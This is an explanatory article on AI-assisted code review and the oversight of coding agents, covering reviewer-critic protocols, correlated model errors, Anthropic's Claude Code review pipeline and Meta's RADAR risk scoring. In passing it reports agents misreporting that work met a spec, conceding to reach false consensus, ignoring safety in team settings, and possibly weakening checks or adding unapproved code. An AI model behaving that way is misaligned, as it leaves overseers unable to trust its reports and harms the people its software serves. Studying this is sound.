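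Giving a reviewer a fresh context may do little by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and talk scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. It scored them by F1, which is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of a reviewer's comments that match a planted error and *R* is the share of planted errors the reviewer finds. Claude scored 0.271 when it reviewed the work in the same session and 0.286 in a new one, a difference well within chance. The reviewer in the new session did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a fresh context.

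### Google's critic and Block's coach

In August 2025, Google added a critic to its coding agent, Jules. The critic reads the finished change and its description in one pass, before the user sees the code (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*). It might flag a change that compiles but silently drops a required field. Jules then revises the code itself, and the critic can review it again until it has no more objections. Korevec and colleagues give no figures for how many faults the critic finds, and they still advise users to review the code carefully.

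*Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025), from the research group at the payments company Block, separates the roles further. A "player" agent writes the software, and a "coach" agent checks it against a page of requirements that both have. Each turn starts with new instances of both agents. A run typically has at most ten turns, and a successful one ends when the coach approves the work. The coach disregards the player's own report. In one test, the player reported that its calculator service met the specification, but the coach found several gaps, including that the service did not require encrypted (HTTPS) connections.

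Block also had six tools build the same program for browsing code repositories. It scored g3, its coach-and-player system, at 5 out of 5 for completeness. Goose, another Block agent, scored 4.5 and took about seven minutes, while g3 took about three hours. Block did the scoring on a single application, and the tools did not all use the same model, so the extra half point is weak evidence that the coach helps.

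When Block withheld the coach's feedback, the player found something to improve in each of four rounds, but the finished program could not load a repository. Although this was only one run, it suggests that more rounds of self-review are a poor substitute for another agent's objections.

Nobody checks the coach, however. If it invents a fault, the player will try to fix it.

### Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic

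Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, add an agent whose job is to check the review. Their protocol has three roles. The main agent writes and edits the code, the reviewer looks for faults in it, and the critic looks for faults in the review. The work goes through these steps:

1. The main agent produces a version of the code, or of a plan, with a log of what has changed.
2. The reviewer reads that version and lists bugs, missed edge cases and errors of logic. It ends by approving the version or asking for changes.
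3. A new critic reads the same material and the review. It considers whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers with a revised review, and the critic judges again, for up to five rounds.
5. The main agent edits the code to address the agreed review, and the process starts again on the new version.

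Nobody edits the code during steps 2 to 4, because the main agent might otherwise start "fixing" something that the critic was about to reject. The protocol accepts a version only if the reviewer finds no faults on first reading and the critic agrees at once.

Every role used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the experiment tests separate contexts and roles but not different models. Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with five simpler or larger arrangements. In "zero-shot", one agent writes the code and nobody reviews it. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises its own work. The next two add one or two independent reviewers. MARS, an earlier design by other researchers, has three reviewers that never see each other's comments and a fourth agent that weighs their comments.

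The experiments used three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has contest-style programming problems. SWE-PRBench has 100 real pull requests, and a GPT-5.2 judge matches the agents' comments with those of the human reviewers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real GitHub issues, and hidden tests check whether the agent has fixed each one.

| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench, 105 tasks | Its 57 hard tasks | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified |
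|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | 71.6% |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review with evidence rules | 3 | – | – | 0.533 | – |

The gains are modest. On LiveCodeBench, the protocol solved five more tasks than MARS, a difference that could easily be chance, and Qiu and Gill give no confidence intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 18 more issues than zero-shot but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Some of the gain on that benchmark may come from planning, because the protocol also reviewed a written plan before any coding and MARS did not.

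Two of the GitHub issues show how the exchange can help or harm. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart also wiped its label settings. Zero-shot and MARS both restored the settings afterwards, in patches of 45 and 50 lines that failed the hidden tests. The reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic spotted it, and the main agent removed the cause in about 20 lines. In the astronomy library astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the issue. The main agent added code to handle that case, and its patch failed, while zero-shot's smaller patch passed.

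### Agreement without evidence

On SWE-PRBench, the first version of the protocol scored lower than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill found two causes when they looked at individual cases. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three vague worries. The critic agreed with all of them and added a guess, and the judge counted three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug, which MARS caught.

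Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The exchange is meant to end in agreement, so an agent can finish it by conceding. The result looks like two independent checks to anyone who hasn't read the exchange.

Their remedy changed only the prompts, which now let the critic choose among three verdicts. If the critic agrees with the review, the reviewer must keep every comment as it is. If the critic disagrees and cites code that contradicts the review, the reviewer corrects or withdraws the comment. If the critic raises a concern that it cannot support with code, the reviewer must either cite code that confirms the fault and keep the comment, or cite code that refutes it and withdraw the comment.

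With these rules, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest score of the methods tested. For comparison, if human reviewers made three comments on a change and an agent made five, two of which matched, the agent would have *P* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.67, giving an F1 of 0.5.

Qiu and Gill diagnosed the problem and tested the remedy on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller on other pull requests. The benchmark also scores agents on how closely their comments resemble human ones, so an agent loses points for finding a real bug that the human reviewers missed. The new prompt tells the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic reports, which could let in the kind of guess that spoiled the first case.

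### One comment, from objection to repair

Suppose an agent has written the online shop's cancellation function, and the reviewer comments that a logged-in customer might be able to cancel someone else's order. The critic replies that the sign-in system probably prevents this. Under the original rules, the reviewer could drop the comment as speculative, and the two agents would then agree to approve a change with a serious security hole.

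Under the evidence rules, the critic has to cite code or admit that it has none. It has found no code that checks who owns the order, so it can only raise a concern. The reviewer then has to look for proof, and cites the line that fetches the order by its number alone and the line that checks only whether the customer has logged in. The critic agrees, and the comment stays. The main agent adds the missing check, and a fresh review of the new version begins.

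If the critic had instead found code that rejects requests for other customers' orders, it would have cited that code, and the reviewer would have withdrawn the comment. In both cases, a person can check the outcome by reading a few lines. The rules don't help, though, if neither agent looks for code that checks who owns the order.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2), so 40 in 1,000 get through. If they miss the same faults, 200 get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. At *r* = 0.5 it is 12%, three times the share for independent reviewers.

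In Song's experiment, one Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, the two reviews found 85 (56.7%), fewer than the roughly 96 expected if they had caught errors independently. Two Claude reviews together found only 64 (42.7%).

A review by a different model therefore added more than a second session with the same one. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer of this material. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because a program matched comments to errors partly by comparing their words with descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English.

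Studies of models' answers also find that different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, and so do more accurate models. On one leaderboard, according to Song, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. In that study, the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

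The same happens when models write code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. This share rose to about 72% for edge cases, where a second opinion would be most useful. Letting three programs vote on each answer achieved 43% of the improvement possible if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when all three came from one model.

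Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs to the same missile-defence specification. This time, coding agents wrote 48 programs good enough to test, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Monperrus also wrote the case for ending human code review described earlier.

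Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. By analogy, a second reviewer is likely to be more useful against an unusual mistake than against one that models commonly make.

Review by a different model can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's reviews of drafts by Codex with GPT-5.5 led to repairs of 26 failing programs but broke 5 working ones. Codex's reviews of Claude's drafts led to 3 repairs and 13 breakages, which was significantly worse than no review. Codex did better reviewing its own drafts, with 21 repairs and 6 breakages. Before relying on a pair of models, a team would have to test them with the same model writing and the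 same model reviewing as in actual use.

The most discouraging figures come from Cuadron and Gupta, who had ten models judge finished code, half of it correct. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lenient models, including all the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

This was a hard test because the agent that wrote each wrong program had already missed its faults, but those are the faults a second reviewer is supposed to catch. The result is consistent with Sashiko's reported success on kernel bugs, since that figure left out false alarms.

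### When every agent leaves it to another

Adding agents can also change how carefully each one checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

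It was impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The results therefore show which goal the agents favoured, but little about how well they can program.

Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

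Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams less often ran the whole program on real data, less often noticed that it was sending sick patients home, and less often tried to fix this when they noticed. Some wrote that another agent should deal with it. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. They observed these behaviours without controlling them, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

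Review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Review probably fell short partly because each reviewer judged only part of the program. In the online shop, one agent might write the refund and another the notice to the warehouse. Each part could pass review even if, together, they let the shop refund customers for boxes that have already left.

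Naming a safety lead worked much better on the sepsis task. One programmer became responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, enough to close the whole gap. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements, the gain rose to 32 points.

On the news task, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. The lead and the document together added 8.5 points and closed about two thirds of the gap. The remedy therefore depended on the task. The researchers tested only Claude models.

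### What is left for the person

Qiu and Gill instruct Claude Code to refer a dispute to the user if the reviewer and critic still disagree after seven rounds. A person should be able to settle many of these disputes quickly, because the evidence rules narrow the argument to a few lines of code. Others are about what the software should do, such as whether customer service may cancel an order for someone who phones in, and reading the code can't settle those.

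Agents can also agree on something nobody wanted, as when they added the unrequested code to astropy. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that only the person who wrote a request can judge the result. That person may not need to read code to help. Agents completed 59% of the chains, instead of 51%, when they were told from outside that their work had failed, without being told why, and were given one chance to repair it.

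Rejections help more when they include details. In a further test with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without details. Occasional mistakes by the person matter little, since rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered performance by at most 2 points. The shop's owner could therefore try the cancel button after each request and report exactly what happened.

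Someone also has to audit the reviewers. A team could plant 50 known faults in copies of its code and count how many each reviewer finds. If two reviewers each miss 10, and their misses are independent, both would miss about 2 of the same faults. If both miss 8 of the same faults, the second reviewer adds very little, and the team should try a different model or have a person read the kinds of change where both reviewers miss faults. The team should also leave some copies without planted faults to count false alarms.

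Planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. When a fault reaches users, a person should therefore check the review that let it through to see whether both agents missed it or one raised it and then gave way. A missed fault may call for a new test or a different reviewer, while a dropped objection points to a problem with the rules for settling disagreements.

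## Anthropic's Claude Code team: layers of checks and at most one person

Anthropic's Claude Code team combines AI reviewers with most of the other checks described so far, and sets how many people must approve each change based on its risk. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Wang (2026) described the process in October in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Morgan Westlee Lunt and Addy Osmani, who made the case for "lit" factories. All three wrote for Anthropic, which sells the AI reviewer that does most of the reading.

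### From a request to a merge

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to add a keyboard shortcut to Claude Code that clears a half-written message. Before there is a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. The team gives Claude something it can run or compare, such as a screenshot to match against the design, and asks it to show the output. Anthropic says that the agents' instruction files contain its rules for secure code, and that the relevant file gets a new rule when an agent discovers a new class of bug.

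Opening the pull request starts CI, which checks the code's style and data types, runs tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the program. Any failure blocks the merge. For example, CI should catch a shortcut that works on a Mac but crashes the Windows version.

Several Claude agents also look for bugs in parallel. Verifier agents vote on each reported bug, and the review lists only the bugs they confirm, ranked by severity. A separate review checks for security faults. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

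The vote is mainly a way to cut false alarms. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 80% of the real bugs it reviews and 20% of the false ones. If they judge independently, a majority accepts about 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false ones. If they always agree, the figures stay at 80% and 20%. Either way, the vote cannot recover a bug that none of the agents reported.

Next, a classifier reads the change and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The shortcut might not need anyone's approval. The change then enters a merge queue, which applies it to the latest version of the shared code and runs the checks again, because two changes can each pass on their own but fail together. This could happen if a colleague has just assigned the same key to another command.

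### Release and rollback

After the merge, the shortcut sits behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the "latest" release channel, and later those on the stable channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. If people lose messages they wanted to keep, the team can turn off the flag, merge a fix or revert the change.

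Rollback is a form of human oversight that doesn't require reading code. Someone who has never seen the code for the shortcut can notice that it deletes messages and have it switched off. But this works only if someone notices in time and switching the feature off undoes the harm or at least stops it early.

Internal use will miss some faults. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that before customers get a feature, it needs a certain number of active users inside Anthropic and a certain share who keep using it. These thresholds measure whether employees like the feature. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing in 5,000 internal sessions, and whoever encounters it must still recognise it as a fault. Employees may also have newer computers and more typical setups than some customers.

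According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, code for billing, the auto-updater and the files that control CI always needs a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

Rollback is a poor remedy in all three places. It does not recover money lost to a billing error, and a broken auto-updater may be unable to deliver its own repair. A bad change to the CI files could turn off a check that every later change relies on, and nobody would see a failure. In the July interview, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar gave another example, the system prompt, which contains Claude Code's standing instructions. A code owner, an engineer responsible for that area, must approve any change to it.

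### At most one person, who may be the author

The team's goal is for most pull requests in the Claude Code repositories to merge with at most one person involved, with no increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so if an engineer asks an agent for a change, tries it and merges it, the change counts toward the goal even though no colleague has looked at it.

The developer who launched the agent can therefore be both the author and the only reviewer, so a mistake in their own instructions may go unnoticed. An engineer who asked for the shortcut without considering that people might press it by accident may also overlook this when testing it.

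An author may also have little direct involvement in a change. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels, and Wu said in July that it landed 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. A user can tell it once to watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request to fix each one, so it may write a fix that nobody specifically requested. The team's rule on responsibility, "You land it, you own it", is clear when an engineer merges a change, but less so when the only human contribution was a standing instruction from weeks before.

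Wang and colleagues gauge how much human time review takes by tracking the number of human approvals per pull request, the number of human comments and how long each pull request waits for a person. For approvals, they look at the 95th percentile as well as the median, because a few changes may need several people even when a typical change needs none.

If these were the only measures, a team could score well by reviewing nothing, so the rates of reverts and incidents are included as a check. If the team saves an hour of reading but then spends two hours repairing a fault that a reviewer would have caught, it has lost an hour, which should appear as a revert or an incident. But if work moves to a later stage without causing either one, the team will appear to have saved time.

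### What the revert figures show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These headline figures do not show whether the incident rate changed.

A lower share of reverted merges does not necessarily mean fewer reverts. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by a fifth. For example, 1,000 merges with 5% reverted makes 50 reverts, while 2,000 merges with 3% reverted makes 60. With exactly double the merges, the share would have to halve to keep the number of reverts level. Anthropic reports both figures as "more than", so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

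The share is the better measure of how reliable each change is, and by that measure the team did well. The number matters more to customers and to the engineer on call, who has to deal with every failure however many changes succeed. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (2026), another software company's account of its own experience, shows why a team should watch both. As AI came to write most of the company's new code, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion. The rate per change stayed about the same, but the company had more than twice as many incidents to handle.

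Many faults also don't lead to reverts. The team can respond to a problem by switching off a flag or merging a repair, and neither is a revert. A repair slightly lowers the share of merges that are reverted, because it adds a merge. Agents have made repairs much easier, so a team may now repair a change that it would have reverted a year ago, which lowers its revert rate without improving the code. Splitting work into smaller pull requests can have the same effect. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works but will be hard to change next year. Changes merged in late September also had less time to cause trouble before the results came out in mid-October.

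Anthropic's models improved over the same months. Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) lists the public releases: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Employees may have had some of them earlier. A better model makes fewer mistakes when writing code and probably catches more when reviewing it, so the revert rate might have fallen under the old review process too.

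The figures are good evidence that the team's speed did not cause a visible collapse in quality, but they cannot show how much the review process contributed. To learn more, the team could have an engineer read a random sample of the changes that the classifier clears without a person, and count the serious faults.

### From comments in March to approvals in November

Anthropic's public position on approvals changed within the year. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced the AI reviewer to customers and said the reviewer would not approve pull requests, because that was "still a human call". The company had already been running it on nearly all its own pull requests. Output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used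 the tool to 54% afterwards.

That increase shows that more changes got some real attention, but not how many faults the comments prevented or how many a person would have found in the same code. The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't count wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking.

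A case from March is more persuasive than the percentages. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the reviewer flagged that it would break authentication, the step that confirms who a user is. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. The case also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk.

By July, Claude alone was reviewing more and more of the changes to the product's "outer layers", Wu said, while code owners still reviewed all changes to its core. The team had taken more than six months to reach this point. It started by having a person review every change, and stopped requiring this for particular files once the AI reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there".

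An automated reviewer that has caught all 30 known issues in a set of files could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%, because the sample is small (the upper 95% confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%). This estimate excludes faults that neither the person nor the reviewer noticed. Once people stop reading those files, the team loses its main way of discovering what the reviewer misses and has to wait for bugs to show up in use.

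After an incident, the team adds the responsible pull request to a test set for the reviewer, so the set covers only faults that have already done damage. According to paddo, the team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score on this set. Few of the other teams described here test their reviewers so systematically.

In October, the published process allowed some changes to merge with no human approval. On 23 November, Anthropic began offering something similar to customers. KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents. One reviews pull requests, and another fixes failed checks and answers comments. The third, Claude Approvals, which is in beta, reads a rule file in the repository to work out who still needs to approve a change, and can approve it itself. In September, GitHub had added an option, off by default, for its own reviewer to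 approve changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

Under this arrangement, whoever can edit the rules controls every approval based on them. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a related command that opens a pull request and then works on failed checks and comments for up to seven days. As a safeguard, the command will not commit changes to files containing the agents' instructions or the repository's automation settings, so a person has to commit those separately. Otherwise, an agent working through a long list of failed checks might find it easiest to weaken the checks.

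A team can also accidentally let an agent approve changes. Anthropic's training material for customers warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a project requires. It recommends giving every file a human code owner whose approval is required, and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents. Approvals should also lapse when anyone adds a new commit. Otherwise, after a person approves a safe version of a change, an agent could add code that nobody has approved.

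Customers who follow this advice will have more human review than the Claude Code team does, but the team is stricter about its AI reviewer's findings. These block a merge within the team, while for customers they neither approve nor block a pull request, according to the documentation in Anthropic's *Code Review*. The product alone therefore does not reproduce the process behind the team's results. It is also expensive. In March, a review cost $15 to $25 on average, so a company with 100 pull requests a day would have paid $1,500 to $2,500 daily.

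### Claude reviewing Claude

paddo's main objection is that Claude does every part of the AI review. If all the agents that look for bugs have the same blind spot, more of them will not help, and neither will a vote. In paddo's own tests on real changes from a working codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 passed them each time.

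paddo's workflow adds a review by a model from another company. The logs from 20 September to 27 October contain 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked, and in 29 it found a serious one. One was a refund that the program counted twice after the payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

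The 44 serious bugs are less independent than they look, because they came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found any were of one large pull request. Some of the bugs came from code added between the two reviews. paddo ran the Claude reviews at medium effort and, unlike Song, did not test how much a second Claude review would have found. Even so, a missed double refund is serious enough that a team could reasonably pay for another model to review code that handles money.

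More review also creates problems. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes another problem from the team's account, in which a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

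Engineers who rebuilt Anthropic's system for storing code, quoted by Willison, found adversarial review very effective but sometimes "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to guard against hypothetical problems. The reviewer in the astropy example made the same kind of mistake. Deciding that a possible fault is too unlikely to be worth more code takes some knowledge of how people will use the software, and an experienced engineer still adds a good deal here.

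### Thirty thousand merges a day

Claude Code has its own repository. Most of Anthropic's other code is in a much larger one, where the volume has grown faster. Anthropic (2026) reports that merged changes there averaged about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September.

The comparison probably overstates the usual level, because it sets an average for May against a peak in September. In the daily chart that Willison reproduces, merges run at about 17,000 a day in early September and peak at 30,401 on the 9th. The peak is twelve times the May average, while the early September level is about seven times. Both are far more than people could read. At five minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people.

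The chart also shows a "quiet week" at the end of July, when merges fell below 1,000 a day, compared with 6,000 to 8,000 on weekdays earlier that month. If staff were on a break that week, most changes must still have depended on people to start or finish them, even if nobody read the code.

At this volume, the checks become hard to run, and Anthropic names source control, builds and CI as the new bottleneck. Its CI system fetches a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, more than 800 times for every merge even on the busiest day, though some of those copies are for changes that never merge. Seven people built a replacement for Git, the standard tool for storing code and its history, and the company moved to it in five months. A company that replaces human reading with automatic checks has to budget for this infrastructure as well as for the AI reviewer, because engineers would be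 under pressure to run fewer checks if CI were slow.

### Keeping a shared understanding

Wang and colleagues recognise that code review also spreads understanding, but in one of their measures they treat human comments as something to reduce. A team that cuts these comments needs another way to teach its junior engineers.

On the Claude Code team, Shihipar said, the author of a complex pull request may have Claude write a separate document that explains the change to colleagues before they review it. People also work with Claude in shared Slack channels, where a product manager might ask for a first version, a designer might adjust it and an engineer might finish it in the same conversation. Colleagues can see what each of them asked for and why, which a finished change often doesn't show. Shihipar thinks this also teaches people to use Claude better.

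The team also asks Claude for explanations that people used to get from each other. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes replacing the question "Who made this change?" with direct questions to Claude, such as what caused a fault or why a decision was made. This is faster than finding a colleague who remembers. But an engineer has to suspect that something is wrong before asking about it, and someone who has read the code is more likely to suspect it.

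According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was already true of most large products when people wrote all the code. Oversight depends more on whether someone understands each critical part well enough to refuse a bad change. Code owners do this for the core of Claude Code, as long as they keep reading the changes they approve. In the outer layers, people may learn how the code works only when it fails. The team could measure the effect by comparing how long engineers take to find the cause of an incident in code that has an owner and in code that only Claude has reviewed.

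## Meta's RADAR: a risk score decides which changes a person reads

At Meta, as on Anthropic's Claude Code team, some changes now merge without anyone reading them. A system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) selects these changes and sends the rest to human reviewers. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe RADAR in detail in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, though they are evaluating their own employer's system.

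Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the average change merged by a person roughly doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of agents. That works out to about three times as much code per developer. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

### From code freezes to a risk score

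RADAR relies on a model that Meta developed for another purpose. Meta used to pause code merges during holidays and major events, because a failure would affect more users and fewer engineers would be around to fix it. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains that release engineers first decided what to freeze, and that experts later listed parts of the code nobody could change during a freeze. Such a list blocks even harmless edits to comments in those parts of the code.

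The Diff Risk Score replaced the list with an estimate of how likely each change is to cause a production incident. An early version used about a dozen facts about a change, but not the code itself. These included how many files the change touched, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident and how many changes its author had merged. The later version is a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 otherwise. The model takes a new change's title, test plan and code as input, and the score is the probability it gives to the label 1.

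According to Meta (2025), developers used the score during a major partner event in 2024 to merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on the running service.

RADAR uses the risk score to help decide whether a person reviews a change at all. Previously, the score determined when a change could merge during a freeze, and people still reviewed the code. The 2024 model learned from changes that had normally gone through human review, so a low score meant that similar changes rarely caused incidents after a person had looked at them. Such changes might cause more incidents without that review.

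### How RADAR sorts and checks a change

RADAR first checks whether a person or a bot wrote the change and, for a bot, which tool produced it. Some tools apply fixed transformations, such as replacing an old function with a new one throughout the code. People vet the transformation once, and RADAR then accepts the resulting changes without an AI review of each one. A language model's output can vary, so each change it writes needs its own review.

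Many of the agents' changes come from RACER, a Meta tool for maintenance work such as deleting unused code, fixing broken tests and simplifying complicated functions. RACER works from runbooks, each a prewritten prompt for one type of change. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rarely reverted or rejected them, and there were enough of them to judge by. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

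RADAR then excludes from approval any change to open-source code or to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts), and any change that needs additional reviews. If a person wrote the change, RADAR also checks their role and experience, and whether they belong to a team with someone on call.

The change must then have a low enough risk score. Meta expresses the limit as a percentile, so P20 means only the safest 20% of changes qualify. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the AI reviewer does nearly all the filtering.

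The AI reviewer checks the code against a list of safe signals and a list of risk signals. The safe signals include formatting, documentation, added tests, removal of unused code and restructuring that doesn't change behaviour. The risk signals include logic errors, security holes, slow code and large structural changes. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. A change with no risk signals passes this check only if the reviewer classifies everything in it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes with a confidence of 8 turn out to be harmful, so it's hard to judge how strict this threshold is.

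Finally, the change has to pass automatic checks such as tests. A bot's change then waits for a set period during which a human reviewer can still reject it. This wait protects users only if someone has a reason to look at the change, and Adams and colleagues don't say how long the wait is or how often anyone objects.

A change written by a person has two stages of approval. If it passes the first, the author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the stricter second stage, it needs no human review, though the author can still ask for a human reviewer.

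| Type of change | Risk score must be among the safest | AI reviews each change | Main condition on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | No limit | No | People have vetted the transformation |
| Agent's change from a trusted runbook | 50% | Yes | Clean 60-day record and a daily limit |
| Other bot's AI-generated change | 20% | Yes | People have vetted the tool |
| Person's change | 5% by default | Yes | Author has a suitable role and experience |

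It makes sense that people face a stricter limit than agents, because a trusted runbook makes one narrow type of change and has a record of doing it safely, whereas a person's next change could be almost anything. The changes counted as a person's may also include code that a developer had an agent write. The most trusted agents in RADAR do routine maintenance, so their record is weak evidence of how safely agents build new features.

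### One agent's change

Suppose the online shop uses RADAR, and an agent following a trusted runbook for removing unused code deletes a function that once printed gift receipts. The runbook has a clean record and is below its daily limit, and the code isn't in an excluded area. The change's risk score is at the 38th percentile, which is within the 50% limit. If the change had come from a bot with the 20% limit, or from a person with the default 5% limit, it would have gone to a human reviewer.

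The AI reviewer finds nothing that calls the function, classifies the change as removal of unused code and gives a confidence of 9. The tests pass and the waiting period begins. An engineer who looks at the change might remember that a job run every December builds the function's name from pieces of text, so searching the code doesn't find the call. The engineer could then reject the change. If nobody looks, the change merges, and the shop discovers the mistake when the job fails in December.

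If the agent had also changed how the shop rounds refunds, the AI reviewer should have sent the whole change to a person, because deciding how to round a refund takes human judgement.

### What a risk score catches and misses

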